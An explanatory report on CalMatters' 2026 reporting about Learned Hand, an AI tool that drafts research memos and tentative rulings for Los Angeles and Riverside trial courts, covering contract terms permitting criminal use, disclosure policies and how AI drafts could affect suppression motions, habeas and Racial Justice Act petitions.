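# CalMatters' 2026 reporting on the Learned Hand court AI and criminal cases in Los Angeles and Riverside

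## What is Learned Hand, and what work does it do for judges?

On 26 May 2026, the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters reported in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that the trial courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties were testing Learned Hand, an AI tool that drafts research memos and orders for judges. The courts were using it mainly in civil cases, but contracts and emails that CalMatters obtained left open the possibility of using it in criminal cases, where a ruling can keep a person in prison. Neither court's policy requires anyone to tell the people in a case that the tool helped with it, unless AI wrote an entire document.

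### How a written motion becomes an order

Each of California's 58 counties has a trial court, called a superior court, that hears both civil and criminal cases. The Los Angeles court is the largest trial court in the United States. It has nearly 600 judicial officers (judges, plus commissioners and others with a judge's powers) and takes in about 1.2 million new cases a year, according to Learned Hand's release announcing the test there. That is roughly 2,000 new cases a year for each judicial officer, though a small claim and a class action each count as one. The court has 36 courthouses and serves a population of almost 10 million (Superior Court of Los Angeles County, 2026).

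Much of a civil judge's work is ruling on written motions, which ask the court to order something without a trial. In an invented example, Ana Ruiz slips on spilled juice in a supermarket and sues. The store moves for summary judgment, which asks the judge to end the case because no important fact is really in dispute. It files a legal brief, a list of the facts it considers settled, the cleaning log for that afternoon and sworn testimony from the employee who kept the log. The store argues that the employee swept the aisle fifteen minutes before the fall, so it had no fair chance to find the spill. Ruiz files an opposition with a photograph showing that the juice had dried at the edges, and the store files a reply. By then the file may run to several hundred pages.

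A research attorney, a lawyer employed by the court to study filings and write memos or drafts for judges, is often the first person there to read all this closely. Kralik (2026) drew on sixteen years as a Los Angeles judge to describe this arrangement in *Keep humans on the bench*. The research attorney works under the judge's direct supervision and can learn the judge's approach. A judge who finds the work poor can ignore it or have the attorney reassigned. Kralik threw some memos away because he did not need "a third bad brief" on top of the two from the parties. His last research attorney knew his views well enough that he came to treat her work as an extension of his own.

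The next step is the tentative ruling, a provisional decision that the judge prepares before the hearing and may change after it. *Tentative Rulings in California Trial Courts* (Konik, 2014) traces the practice to Judge Shirley Hufstedler, whom many credit with introducing it to American courts while she sat in the Los Angeles court's motions department. Customs differ by court. Orange County Superior Court tells lawyers on its *Civil Tentative Rulings* page to expect most postings by 3 p.m. the day before the hearing. Judges sometimes had help writing these rulings even before AI. Crawford Appleby, now in private practice, told Kaplan in *Promoting Access to Justice Through Tentative Rulings in California* that he had spent a few years as a law clerk at the Los Angeles court helping judges draft them.

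At the hearing, the lawyers can address the tentative ruling directly because they know which point they have to rebut. The judge may then adopt, amend or drop the ruling, and only the order that follows binds the parties. On Orange County's timetable, a tentative ruling for the supermarket would give Ruiz's lawyer one evening to work out what persuaded the judge and prepare a response.

### The company

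Shlomo Klapper founded Learned Hand in 2024. According to his speaker biography from Stanford Law School, *Shlomo Klapper*, he had clerked for Judge Steven Menashi on the federal appeals court in New York, litigated commercial disputes at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and worked with business and government clients as a deployment strategist at the data-analysis company Palantir. The company and its product share their name with Learned Hand, a twentieth-century federal judge who used an algebraic formula to express a barge owner's duty of care.

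Klapper argues that software for lawyers does not suit judges, and the company markets its own as the only AI built exclusively for the judiciary. Besides Los Angeles, the company lists the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states as customers. It named none of those trial courts in its March 2026 release, so the figure is hard for outsiders to check. The Michigan contract is better documented. Learned Hand (2025) announced it in August 2025, after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases. This is a sensible test because a finished human answer already exists, but the announcement gave no scores.

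### From case file to draft

Nearly all public information about how the product works comes from the company, either directly or through journalists and directories that repeat its description. Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI*, an entry in a directory of legal software, gives one of the fuller accounts, though its text probably originated with the company. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) gives another, in which the Los Angeles radio station relays a newspaper report at length. The following example applies the steps they describe to the supermarket motion. It illustrates the product's design, and no court has reported these results.

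A judge or staff member uploads the briefs and evidence, such as a cleaning log, testimony or a photograph, or the software pulls them from the court's case-management system. The software then follows a workflow specific to the type of motion. Legaltech Hub lists workflows for summary judgment, motions to compel (which ask the court to make the other side hand something over), demurrers (which argue that a complaint fails in law even if everything in it is true) and preliminary approval of class-action settlements. Kralik reported that by August 2026 the company's website also offered workflows for motions in limine, which ask the court to settle before trial what evidence a jury may hear, and for post-conviction relief, which covers the ways a convicted person can ask a court to undo or change a conviction or sentence outside the ordinary appeal. The company was therefore advertising at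 least one criminal use to courts in general.

The choice of workflow matters because the judge must answer a different question for each kind of motion. On summary judgment, the judge decides whether a jury could reasonably believe Ruiz's version, not how long the juice was on the floor. A tool that weighed the evidence and picked the likelier story would be answering the wrong question.

Next the software organises the record by extracting the relevant facts, identifying the disputed ones and lining up each side's arguments. In Ruiz's case, a useful result would pair the photograph of dried juice with the log entry that places the sweep fifteen minutes before the fall, and give a page reference for each.

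The software then does legal research and checks the parties' own citations. According to the directory entry, it confirms that a cited case exists, that the page reference is accurate, and that the court actually held what the brief claims. If the supermarket's lawyers cite a decision for the rule that a sweep within half an hour always protects a store, and the decision held nothing of the kind, the tool should flag it. Ambrogi (2026), a legal journalist who interviewed Klapper for the podcast *LawNext*, described this function as "flagging when lawyers bend the truth".

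The software writes only after these steps. It can produce a research memo, an analysis of a single issue, or a first draft of a tentative ruling or order, which the user edits on screen or exports to Word. In Los Angeles it can also draw on samples of the judge's own writing. KFI AM 640 reported that these samples help to structure arguments and draft rulings. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the story behind KFI's report, said they also help to "reach conclusions". A judge's past rulings reflect the judge's reasoning as well as writing style, and neither account makes clear how much of the reasoning the software is supposed to copy.

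In the supermarket case, the draft might run to five pages and recommend denying the motion because a jury could infer from the dried juice that the spill was older than the last sweep. The judge could click a link in each statement to see the passage in the log or court decision that it relies on, and could ask the software follow-up questions before settling on a text. A final check, called "Deep Verify", compares every sentence of a generated order with the sources it cites. Klapper presents this as the answer to worries about hallucination, which is AI output that states something false as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. The company does not make clear in its release whether ordinary software or a second language model makes the comparison. The links also do not help a judge find evidence that the draft left out.

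CalMatters reported that Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but did not specify the versions or which model does which job. This fits a little oddly with Klapper's description of the product, in the Michigan announcement, as "a closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and guidance from the court, because those companies' models were trained on an enormous range of text. Presumably he meant that the software gives the models only approved documents to work from and requires them to cite those documents. This restricts the sources supplied for a task, but it cannot remove what the models learned in training.

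David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys were using Learned Hand, mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings. Officials there also say that a judge must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. ("AI draft" here means any summary, memo, tentative ruling or order whose text a generative AI system first produced.) In Riverside, seven civil and probate attorneys use the tool, mainly to draft research memos. Jason Galkin, that court's chief executive, said nobody there was using it for tentative rulings. A Riverside judge therefore receives a memo from an attorney who has used the tool, while a Los Angeles judge may be editing a proposed decision that the tool wrote.

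As for quality, the company says it tests for accuracy and bias, and it had published no results when CalMatters reported in May.

### Klapper's argument for AI clerks

Klapper argues that courts need the product to handle a growing volume of work. In the legal newspaper Daily Journal's podcast *Learned Hand founder Shlomo Klapper on AI's role in the judge's chambers* (2026), he said that courts lack resources, that their backlogs are growing, and that a wave of AI-generated litigation will make both problems worse. "The system is drowning and the flood hasn't even started," he said in an account relayed by KFI AM 640. He accepts that courts could perhaps hire more people, but told CalMatters that hiring would not keep pace with an "exponential increase" in work. He wants to "give every single judge and staff attorney their own AI clerk". In its company profile, Learned Hand attributes the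 problem to "under-leverage" as well as understaffing, by which it means that courts are using old tools to meet present-day demand.

The prediction about filings has some support. Futurism reported on a study by Anand Shah of MIT and a colleague, which found that people without lawyers filed about 11 per cent of lawsuits for years, but nearly 17 per cent by the end of 2025. The researchers attribute the rise largely to cheap chatbots. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. Some of those people would no doubt have sued anyway, so the Stanford figure measures how common AI-assisted filing has become and is little guide to how many extra cases it has caused.

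None of this covers criminal cases. The Stanford count is limited to civil suits, and Shah's figures leave out filings by incarcerated people, the group likely to ask for post-conviction relief. California's courts do face a wave of criminal petitions, but it stems from the 2020 Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a charge, conviction or sentence as tainted by racial bias. Extending Klapper's argument to criminal cases would require separate numbers.

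Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, has made the most forceful case for Klapper's side. McCormack (2026), in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, asked readers to think of a mother whose summary judgment motion has sat in a pile for fourteen months, and of a defendant whose post-conviction motion has waited two years because nobody has had time to read it. She also argued that clerks and staff attorneys already draft memos and tentative rulings every day for judges to revise and sign, so an objection to AI drafts applies equally to theirs. The Los Angeles court's spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., made the same comparison. Klapper prefers to call Learned Hand a "judicial sous chef".

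The comparison to a research attorney is fair about the tool's place in the workflow but weaker on supervision. Kralik replies that a research attorney is a person whom one judge trains and can stop relying on, whereas a whole court may use the same software, so one misreading of a precedent could appear in every courtroom that uses it. He does not dispute that the workload is crushing, but he would address it by hiring, and thinks California needs at least 100 more judges and justices.

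Their disagreement depends partly on how much time a judge saves after checking the AI's work, and neither side has given a figure. Checking a draft against several hundred pages of filings also takes hours, and a judge who skips that step saves time by giving up the safeguard that officials cite. Both Klapper and McCormack invoke the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper or more efficient to use, people may use more of it. McCormack takes this to mean that judges will keep their jobs. But if quicker rulings bring more people to court, judges will spend part of the saved time on the new cases, and the backlog may shrink by much less than the tool's speed would suggest.

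### February and March 2026

Both tests began in February 2026. Riverside signed a $10,000 agreement to try the product. Los Angeles signed a contract worth roughly $314,000, or a little over $50,000 for each of the six judges, for a test due to run into early 2027.

The Los Angeles court announced its test on Wednesday 18 March 2026, about a month after starting it. The Daily Journal confirmed the February start the next day in *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026). In the court's release, Presiding Judge Sergio Tapia promised that the tool would not compromise the independence of judicial decisions. Slayton described any use of AI as "limited to administrative or research support", although the release also listed drafting among the tool's functions. Neither official specified which kinds of case the test would cover.

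The Los Angeles Times supplied much of that missing detail the same day. It reported that civil judges were already using the software and that the court expected to apply it mainly to civil motions, such as those for summary judgment and the approval of class-action settlements. According to KFI AM 640's account of the story, the contract also allowed limited future use on applications for post-conviction relief, though nobody was then using the software in any criminal proceeding. The possibility of criminal use was therefore public two months before CalMatters published. KFI's account did not mention motions to suppress evidence, the Racial Justice Act or Riverside.

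## What did CalMatters find in the documents?

The March coverage had described one use in criminal cases under the Los Angeles contract. By late May, CalMatters reporters Cayla Mihalovich and Khari Johnson had obtained documents on both tests, including that contract and emails between Klapper and two Riverside court executives. They also interviewed court officials, public defenders, the Los Angeles district attorney and two Los Angeles judges who would speak only anonymously.

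The article links to other reporting, research and a US Senate press release, but not to the contract or the emails. No public copy of either has surfaced, so outsiders have only the reporters' description and the phrases they quoted.

CalMatters' description of the Los Angeles contract has some outside support. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, reviewed the contract and singled out the same two criminal uses that CalMatters reported. A court spokesperson confirmed another point about the contract's scope by email, and the Los Angeles Times had already reported part of the criminal language in March. However, what CalMatters published doesn't establish the exact wording. It would fit a clause that lets the court use the tool on criminal motions whenever it likes, but also a very different one that first requires the presiding judge's written approval. The only account of the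 Riverside emails is CalMatters' own.

### The records requests

The article came out of a larger project to list the automated systems that governments in California use. Pulitzer Center's *The California AI Inventory Project* (2026) describes a planned public database of these systems. CalMatters' College Journalism Network and graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley are helping to fill it by filing public records requests.

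According to the project page, no law requires governments to disclose such systems. This seems right for courts but a little too broad for the state as a whole. Johnson, in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, explained in June 2026 that a 2023 law requires state agencies to report annually on their "high-risk" automated systems. The law covers software that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions with serious consequences, including in criminal justice, but exempts the judicial branch. The state corrections department therefore has to report the software it uses to score prisoners, but a court would not have to report using AI to draft rulings on those prisoners' petitions.

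So the reporters asked the courts directly, and 51 had replied by publication. If all 51 were superior courts, seven of California's 58 had not replied. CalMatters says it obtained the courts' AI policies through these requests. It does not say how it got the Los Angeles contract and the Riverside emails, but it was most likely through a records request.

The replies showed that a majority of superior courts now have a policy on generative AI. This was expected because the state had set a deadline. Hill (2025), in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, told the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, that courts that did not prohibit generative AI would have to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. Having a policy is therefore a sign that a court has chosen not to ban AI, but poor evidence that anyone there uses it.

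Actual use looked much less common. About a dozen of the 51 courts told CalMatters that they were using Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, or AI products from the legal research publishers LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. The article does not break the figure down or describe what court staff do with these products. An attorney might use one to find cases about slippery floors, and an administrator might use another to edit a budget memo. Learned Hand differs from these products because its maker designed it to turn a motion into a draft ruling.

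The count relies on courts' own reports, and such reports can be badly wrong. In 2025, the agencies covered by the 2023 law reported no high-risk systems. A year later, Johnson found, the number was six. The state's technology department attributed the difference to meeting with the agencies and questioning them more thoroughly. One of the six was COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, which the corrections department had used for at least a decade. A court could just as easily overlook an AI feature in software it already owns, so "roughly a dozen" is probably a minimum.

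### What the Los Angeles contract permits

The court's roughly $314,000 contract includes a roadmap for extending its current civil test of Learned Hand to the criminal, family and probate divisions, according to CalMatters. Family cases include divorce and child custody, and probate cases involve wills, estates and guardianships. The article gives no dates or conditions for the extension, so it is unclear whether the court could begin testing in any of these divisions before the test ends in early 2027.

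The contract allows the court's criminal division to use the tool on motions to suppress and motions for post-conviction relief. A motion to suppress is a defendant's request to exclude evidence that the authorities obtained unlawfully, usually through an illegal search. The March coverage had not mentioned motions to suppress. Judges usually hear them before trial, so the tool could play a part in the cases of people who have not been convicted, on a ruling that may decide whether the prosecution has enough evidence left to continue.

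The contract permits the court to use the tool in criminal cases but does not require it to. CalMatters does not report why the criminal terms are there, though buyers often write contracts broadly to avoid renegotiating them later. Slayton told the reporters that the tool would stay in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable" and that the court would evaluate it every quarter.

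He did not specify what a quarterly evaluation involves, and officials would not describe in detail how they will judge whether the tool is safe for criminal and family cases. A spokesperson later wrote that the court holds the tool to the standards it sets for law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These standards include no pass mark, so a reviewer who found serious errors in three of forty drafts could not tell from them whether the tool had passed. Klapper had said in Learned Hand's March announcement that the court put the company through "a rigorous evaluation" before signing, but the announcement gave no details of that evaluation.

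It is also uncertain how many judges knew about the wider terms. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, told CalMatters that until recently she had not known the tool might be used outside the civil division. She said ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. She would not have learned of the wider use from the March announcement, which promised support "across the full arc of a case" but did not mention criminal, family or probate work. If judges took no part in the negotiations, the contract is weak evidence of what the judges who hear criminal cases want, and better evidence of what the court's administrators were willing to keep available.

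### Decided motions and live cases

The Los Angeles contract also lets the court test the tool on live cases, meaning those still awaiting a decision. The court's spokesperson told CalMatters that the testing uses motions judges have already decided and is separate from live cases.

The supermarket case shows why the difference matters. Suppose a judge denied the store's motion for summary judgment last year. The court could now give the software the same briefs, cleaning log and photograph, and compare its draft with the judge's ruling. If the draft overlooked the dried juice, someone would note the error and Ana Ruiz would lose nothing. In a live test, the judge reads the draft while still deciding how to rule, so the same oversight could end her case unless the judge or an attorney caught it.

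The spokesperson's statement is compatible with the contract, because the court may never have used a permission the contract gives it. But the statement is harder to reconcile with others from the same court. According to Slayton, the six judges in the test and their attorneys were using the tool partly to help draft tentative rulings, which are not needed for motions a judge has already decided.

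The court's statements in March also suggest that not every draft concerned an old motion. KFI AM 640 reported that the court requires judges to edit AI drafts before they become tentative rulings, which would serve little purpose if the drafts were only for old motions. Learned Hand's announcement, which included statements from Slayton and the presiding judge, described the tool as helping judges prepare for and manage "cases before them".

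The spokesperson also said that even if the testing went well, the court was "several months, if not years, away from implementing this type of tool". But by that time the test had been running for about three months, and Slayton was describing in the present tense how the six judges were using the software.

The statements could all be true if the judges are writing practice rulings on old motions, or if the court defines "testing" and "implementing" narrowly enough to exclude what the six judges do. CalMatters reports no such explanation from the court. The statements published so far do not establish whether a Los Angeles judge has read an AI draft before ruling on a motion.

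### The Riverside emails

In Riverside, CalMatters found correspondence about which criminal work the tool might be used for. It does not report any criminal use in the terms of Riverside's $10,000 agreement.

Klapper wrote to Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, and Sarah Hodgson, another court executive. He proposed that the court begin with one common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". He also suggested that Hodgson list the motions and workflows "that generate the most pain". His own examples included the Racial Justice Act, the 2020 law on racial bias in criminal cases.

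Hodgson answered about two weeks later with the motions "that want to drive us into retirement", including motions about attorney fees and discovery motions, which are disputes over what information the other side must hand over. For criminal cases, the court suggested that Klapper focus on "things with the largest ...", such as habeas petitions in death penalty cases and parole revocation. In these petitions, a condemned prisoner asks a court to examine whether the conviction or sentence is lawful, often on grounds outside the trial record. Parole revocation can send a parolee back to custody.

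The seller, rather than the court, therefore raised the Racial Justice Act with Riverside, at least in the passages that CalMatters describes. The court's reported examples were different and included death penalty cases. Klapper had asked which work was most burdensome, so it is not surprising that Hodgson listed work with large records. But a large record also makes a draft harder to check. If the record in a death penalty case fills forty boxes, an attorney who needs help reading it will also struggle to notice what the software left out. The quoted exchange does not address that problem.

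The emails are between a vendor and a prospective or new customer. CalMatters does not give their dates or make clear whether they were sent before or after the court signed in February. It also does not report that Riverside agreed to any of the criminal uses named in the emails. In May, Galkin said the staff were "kicking the tires on the product" to see what it could do. He did not know whether expansion was likely, so the court had set no criteria for it. He said the main question was whether the tool helped the staff.

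Galkin's caution as a buyer is compatible with Klapper's hope, as a seller, of expanding quickly. But that leaves Riverside with a list of criminal tasks it might use the tool for and no stated test the tool must pass first.

### The luncheon and the Racial Justice Act

Judges Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales, who lead the criminal branch of the Los Angeles court, visit courthouses around the county each year to update judges on operations, discuss workload and take questions. At a luncheon in March 2026, according to CalMatters, they told colleagues that the Learned Hand tool could in future help with Racial Justice Act petitions. Some judges first heard of the contract at that presentation.

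One judge who attended told the reporters that after a prisoner filed a petition, the tool could generate a tentative decision. A judge would consider it when choosing whether to deny the petition or let it advance to later stages, which include appointing a lawyer, filing briefs and holding a hearing on the evidence. On this account, judges would use the software before the court had appointed a lawyer to argue the petition.

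The account is one judge's recollection, and that judge strongly disliked the idea. A second unnamed judge also remembered the presentation and told CalMatters that they would not trust the tool even to summarise such a petition. The two recollections are decent support for the claim that the subject came up. The detail about tentative decisions is less certain because the article attributes it to only one judge. The article quotes neither Verastegui nor Rosales and mentions no slides or notes from the event.

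In interviews, Klapper and Slayton denied that the court had any plans to use the tool on Racial Justice Act petitions. A court spokesperson later confirmed by email that the contract permits that use, "but that possibility has not commenced in any way".

These statements do not strictly contradict each other. A contract can permit something that nobody plans to do, and two senior judges can mention a possibility that the executive officer has not adopted. But CalMatters does not explain why the heads of the criminal branch described this possibility to their colleagues if the court did not plan to pursue it. It also does not establish how the contract covers the petitions. The contract may name the Act, or the spokesperson may have read the general term "post-conviction relief" as including it.

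Klapper did not rule out building a Racial Justice Act module, but he said the company would need to evaluate it for bias and develop it with the court. He told the reporters that criminal work called for "even more guardrails than normal" because people's liberty was involved. His denial concerned Los Angeles, so his email to Riverside does not contradict it. But the email shows that he had already suggested these petitions to a court as possible work for Learned Hand.

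The table below sorts the main claims about how the two courts use or might use the tool. Every entry comes from CalMatters, and "document" means one that its reporters described or quoted.

| Use | Source | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Los Angeles** | | |
| Tests in the criminal, family and probate divisions | Document: contract | Permitted |
| Motions to suppress and motions for post-conviction relief | Document: contract | Permitted |
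| Tests on live cases | Document: contract | Permitted |
| Tests on live cases | Court spokesperson, who said tests use decided motions | Denied |
| Research, summaries and help with tentative rulings by six judges and their attorneys | Named official: Slayton | Under way |
| Racial Justice Act petitions | Court spokesperson, on the contract | Permitted, not begun |
| Racial Justice Act petitions | Two unnamed judges, on the March luncheon | Discussed |
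| Racial Justice Act petitions | Named official: Slayton; also Klapper | Plans denied |
| **Riverside** | | |
| Trial use by seven civil and probate attorneys | Named official: Galkin | Under way |
| Tentative rulings | Named official: Galkin | Denied |
| Racial Justice Act work | Document: Klapper's email | Discussed |
| Death penalty habeas petitions and parole revocation | Document: the court's reply | Discussed |

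No document or official quoted in the article indicates that either court is using Learned Hand in criminal cases. The information about criminal cases comes mostly from a signed contract for Los Angeles and entirely from emails for Riverside.

### What the courts would say about notice

CalMatters asked whether plaintiffs were aware that the courts were testing the tool on their cases. Both courts refused to say.

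The question matters even if Los Angeles uses only decided motions, because the parties' briefs and evidence would still have gone into the software. It matters more in Riverside, because the article reports no assurance from that court that its attorneys work only on old cases, and it describes their memos as helping judges reach decisions. When CalMatters reported the refusal, it mentioned only plaintiffs, the people who bring civil suits, and gave no separate answer for the people they sue.

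The two courts' disclosure policies match a clause in the Judicial Council of California's (2025) rule. The clause applies only when the final version of a work provided to the public "consists entirely" of AI output, so it would not ordinarily cover a tentative ruling that a judge has edited.

CalMatters told readers in its headline that they won't know if the tool is looking at their case. The policies and the refusals show that a person in either court has no assurance of being told. Some people may have been told, because judges can mention the tool voluntarily, but neither court would say how often, if ever, that has happened.

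## What would an AI draft do in the criminal proceedings named?

The Los Angeles contract covers motions to suppress and motions for post-conviction relief, and the Riverside emails add parole revocation and death penalty habeas petitions. In most of these proceedings, an AI draft would reach the judge before a hearing where lawyers for both sides can still argue. The main exception is petitions from prisoners without lawyers, which a judge can deny after reading only the papers. Prisoners usually start Racial Justice Act petitions without a lawyer.

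### Motions to suppress

Under section 1538.5 of California's Penal Code, a defendant who wants evidence excluded files a written motion that lists the evidence and argues the law, and the prosecutor can reply in writing. If the police had a warrant, the defendant has the burden of proving a defect in it or in how they carried it out, but the prosecution has the burden of justifying a search without one. The California Supreme Court explained in *People v. Williams* (1999) that when there was no warrant, the defendant only has to point that out and, once the prosecution offers a justification, identify the gaps in it.

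In an invented example, an officer stops Luis Ortega's car at night, searches it without a warrant and finds a gun. The officer writes in his report that he saw the grip poking out from under the seat while he stood at the window. If that is true, the search was probably lawful. Ortega's lawyer argues that nobody could have seen the gun from there, but files no statement from Ortega because the prosecutor could use any inconsistency against him at trial. So the only detailed account of the stop in the file is the officer's.

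At the hearing, the officer testifies, and Ortega's lawyer asks him where he was standing and how dark the tinted glass was. If the officer concedes that he saw the grip only after he opened the door, that answer could decide the motion, and it was in none of the papers. Even if he doesn't, the judge has to decide whether to believe him. Appellate courts usually defer to that judgment because the trial judge watched him testify. An AI draft prepared before the hearing would have had little evidence to weigh against the police report, and would probably have recommended denying the motion.

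Some motions to suppress depend much more on documents. If Ortega argued that a warrant lacked probable cause, the judge would mainly review the sworn statement police used to get the warrant. A defendant who loses the motion at the preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, can often renew it later, largely on the transcript of that hearing. Software could be useful for reviewing these documents. But CalMatters describes the contract as covering motions to suppress in general, and does not report that it is limited to those decided mainly on documents.

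### Habeas petitions and other post-conviction relief

A court spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits using the AI on Racial Justice Act petitions, but CalMatters does not report which other kinds of post-conviction relief the contract covers. California has several, and they give judges different degrees of discretion to rule without a hearing.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1071* (2025) contains the current text of section 1473, which governs habeas petitions. The grounds for relief include false evidence at trial, new evidence that would more likely than not have changed the outcome, and a serious scientific dispute over expert testimony. The judge first decides whether the facts in the petition, if true, would justify relief. If not, the judge can deny the petition without a hearing. Otherwise, the judge orders the state to show cause, meaning explain why the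 court should not grant relief, and holds a hearing if important facts remain in dispute.

Much of the evidence in a habeas case comes from outside the trial record. Suppose a jury convicted a man partly on bite-mark evidence, and dentists have since rejected the method. Under Section 1473, the judge must give great weight to a scientific consensus against the expert's methods. Klapper has described Learned Hand as a closed universe of legal authorities and court guidance, so the tool might not have the dental research unless the prisoner attached it to his petition.

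Section 1172.6 covers some people convicted of murder, attempted murder or manslaughter under theories that the legislature has since narrowed or abolished. A typical petitioner might be a getaway driver whose accomplice shot a shop clerk. In *People v. Lewis* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that a petitioner who files a complete petition and asks for a lawyer gets one before the judge decides whether the case can proceed. The court also told judges not to weigh the evidence at that first stage. If the case goes to a hearing, the prosecution must prove guilt under current law beyond a reasonable doubt.

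An AI draft could easily use the wrong source for the facts of an old murder case. The most convenient summary is usually the statement of facts in the appellate opinion that upheld the conviction. Courts have read section 1172.6 to let the judge at the hearing use that opinion for the case's procedural history, but not as evidence of what happened. A draft that used the statement of facts as evidence could be well written and properly cited but still rest on material the judge had to disregard.

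People who are no longer in custody can use section 1473.7 to ask a court to vacate a conviction or sentence. They might argue that they did not understand the immigration consequences of a guilty plea, that new evidence proves their innocence, or that racial bias tainted the case. The court must hold a hearing unless the prosecution does not object and the judge grants the motion. If an AI draft recommended denial, the judge would therefore still hear arguments for granting the motion before issuing an order.

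### Death penalty cases and parole revocation

Condemned prisoners used to file most habeas petitions directly with the California Supreme Court. Proposition 66, which voters approved in 2016, generally sends these petitions to the superior court that imposed the sentence. This matters a good deal to Riverside County because it accounts for roughly 15 per cent of the state's death row, second only to Los Angeles County, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *California's Landmark Racial Bias Challenge to the Death Penalty Moves Forward*.

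These records are large because a death penalty case includes lengthy jury selection, a trial on guilt and a separate trial on the sentence. New lawyers then add school records, medical files and witness statements that the first lawyers may never have found. The appellate opinions can also be long. Horvitz & Levy's *Three of five death sentences affirmed* (2026), a post on the law firm's blog about the state Supreme Court, reports that four death penalty decisions issued on the same day totaled 604 pages.

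If an AI summary of such a record left out an important passage, the prisoner's lawyer could point it out, but many people on death row have waited years for a lawyer to take their habeas case.

Most parole revocation hearings moved from the state parole board to the superior courts in July 2013. A parole agent files a petition with a report on the person's history, the conditions of release, the alleged violation and why a milder sanction would not work. After a hearing at which the parolee can usually question witnesses, the judge decides whether a violation more likely than not occurred. For most parolees, the penalty is up to 180 days in county jail.

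The file grows with each new report, test result and earlier violation, but it is usually far smaller than a death penalty record. Riverside may have meant the total paperwork across many revocations, but the part of the email CalMatters quoted does not make this clear. An AI draft would have much the same weakness as in Ortega's case, since the main document comes from the agency that wants the person back in custody.

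### Racial Justice Act petitions

Under federal law, a defendant who claims racial discrimination must prove that someone in the case acted with a discriminatory purpose. California's Racial Justice Act removed that requirement, and a petitioner can prove a violation in any of four ways:

- The judge, a lawyer, a police officer, an expert witness or a juror showed bias against the defendant because of race, ethnicity or national origin.
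- One of those people used racially discriminatory language about the defendant at trial, or showed bias there in some other way, even without meaning to.
- The defendant faced a more serious charge or conviction than similar people of other races, and the county's prosecutors showed the same pattern in other cases.
- The defendant received a longer sentence than similar people convicted of the same offence, and the county showed a pattern linked to the race of defendants or victims.

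The petition then goes through several steps, and the petitioner has to show more at the later ones. The table follows sections 745 and 1473 as they have stood since January 2026.

| Step | What the petitioner must show | Result if successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting a lawyer | A plausible allegation of a violation, and no money for a lawyer | The court appoints a lawyer, who may amend the petition |
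| Getting records from the state | Specific facts suggesting that a violation could or might have occurred | The court orders the state to release relevant records |
| Threshold showing | Facts that, if true, make a violation substantially likely: more than a mere possibility, but less than more likely than not | The court orders the state to show cause and holds a hearing |
| Evidentiary hearing | A violation is more likely than not | The court vacates the conviction or sentence, or reduces the conviction in some cases |

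A petitioner can also get a lawyer if the State Public Defender asks the court to appoint one. For judgments entered before 2021, the state can defeat a claim about language or individual bias by proving beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation did not contribute to the judgment.

These rules have changed several times, which can cause problems for any tool that works from stored legal material. On 26 September 2025, the Commission on State Mandates, which decides when counties can recover costs from the state, adopted a decision titled *Criminal Procedure* (2025). *Criminal Procedure* described a petitioner as asking for the state's records after making the threshold showing. Seventeen days later, the governor signed the bill that lets a prisoner ask for records before filing a petition. A draft based on the older description would put the steps in the wrong order while citing a real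 and recent government document.

The meaning of particular words is also hard to settle from past cases. *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (2025), a staff memo from the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code, noted an appellate decision that found no violation when a prosecutor called a defendant a "monster" or "predator" because of the cruelty of his conduct. Three months later, the California Legislature listed both words as examples of language that it believed courts had wrongly allowed.

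In June 2026, the California Supreme Court made its first rulings on the Act. In *People v. Bankston*, Justice Kruger explained that comparing a defendant to an animal can violate the Act, depending on the context, but calling one an "eager beaver" normally would not. The prosecutor had told jurors a story about a Bengal tiger to warn them that Bankston, who is Black, might behave differently outside the courtroom. She described the tiger's fangs and claws, placed it deep in the jungle, and repeatedly called Bankston a "thug". The court decided that "thug" alone might not have been objectionable, but that the argument as a whole appealed to racial bias. It reversed the death sentence and upheld the convictions.

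A tool that searched past decisions for "predator" or "thug" would find holdings that look directly relevant. It would still need the rest of the prosecutor's argument, but a prisoner may have attached only two pages of it.

Claims about county patterns raise a different difficulty, because courts have decided so few of them. The *AB 1958 Kalra Fact Sheet* (March 2026), from the office of Assemblymember Kalra, who wrote the Act, found that only four appeared to have reached a final decision and only one had succeeded. In that case, from Contra Costa County and described by the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code, an expert testified that Black people were almost 44 per cent more likely to face the more serious of two gang allegations. A prisoner working alone would struggle to produce that kind of analysis, and a judge would have almost no successful claims to compare with a new one.

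### The first screening

According to one judge who attended the March luncheon, colleagues there suggested using the tool for tentative decisions on whether to deny petitions or let them advance. Errors are hardest to correct at this stage. The petitioner is usually in prison and has no lawyer. The judge can ask the prosecution for an informal response but does not have to, so the judge might be the only person who reads the petition before the ruling. A prisoner cannot appeal the denial of an ordinary habeas petition and can challenge it only by filing a new petition with the Court of Appeal.

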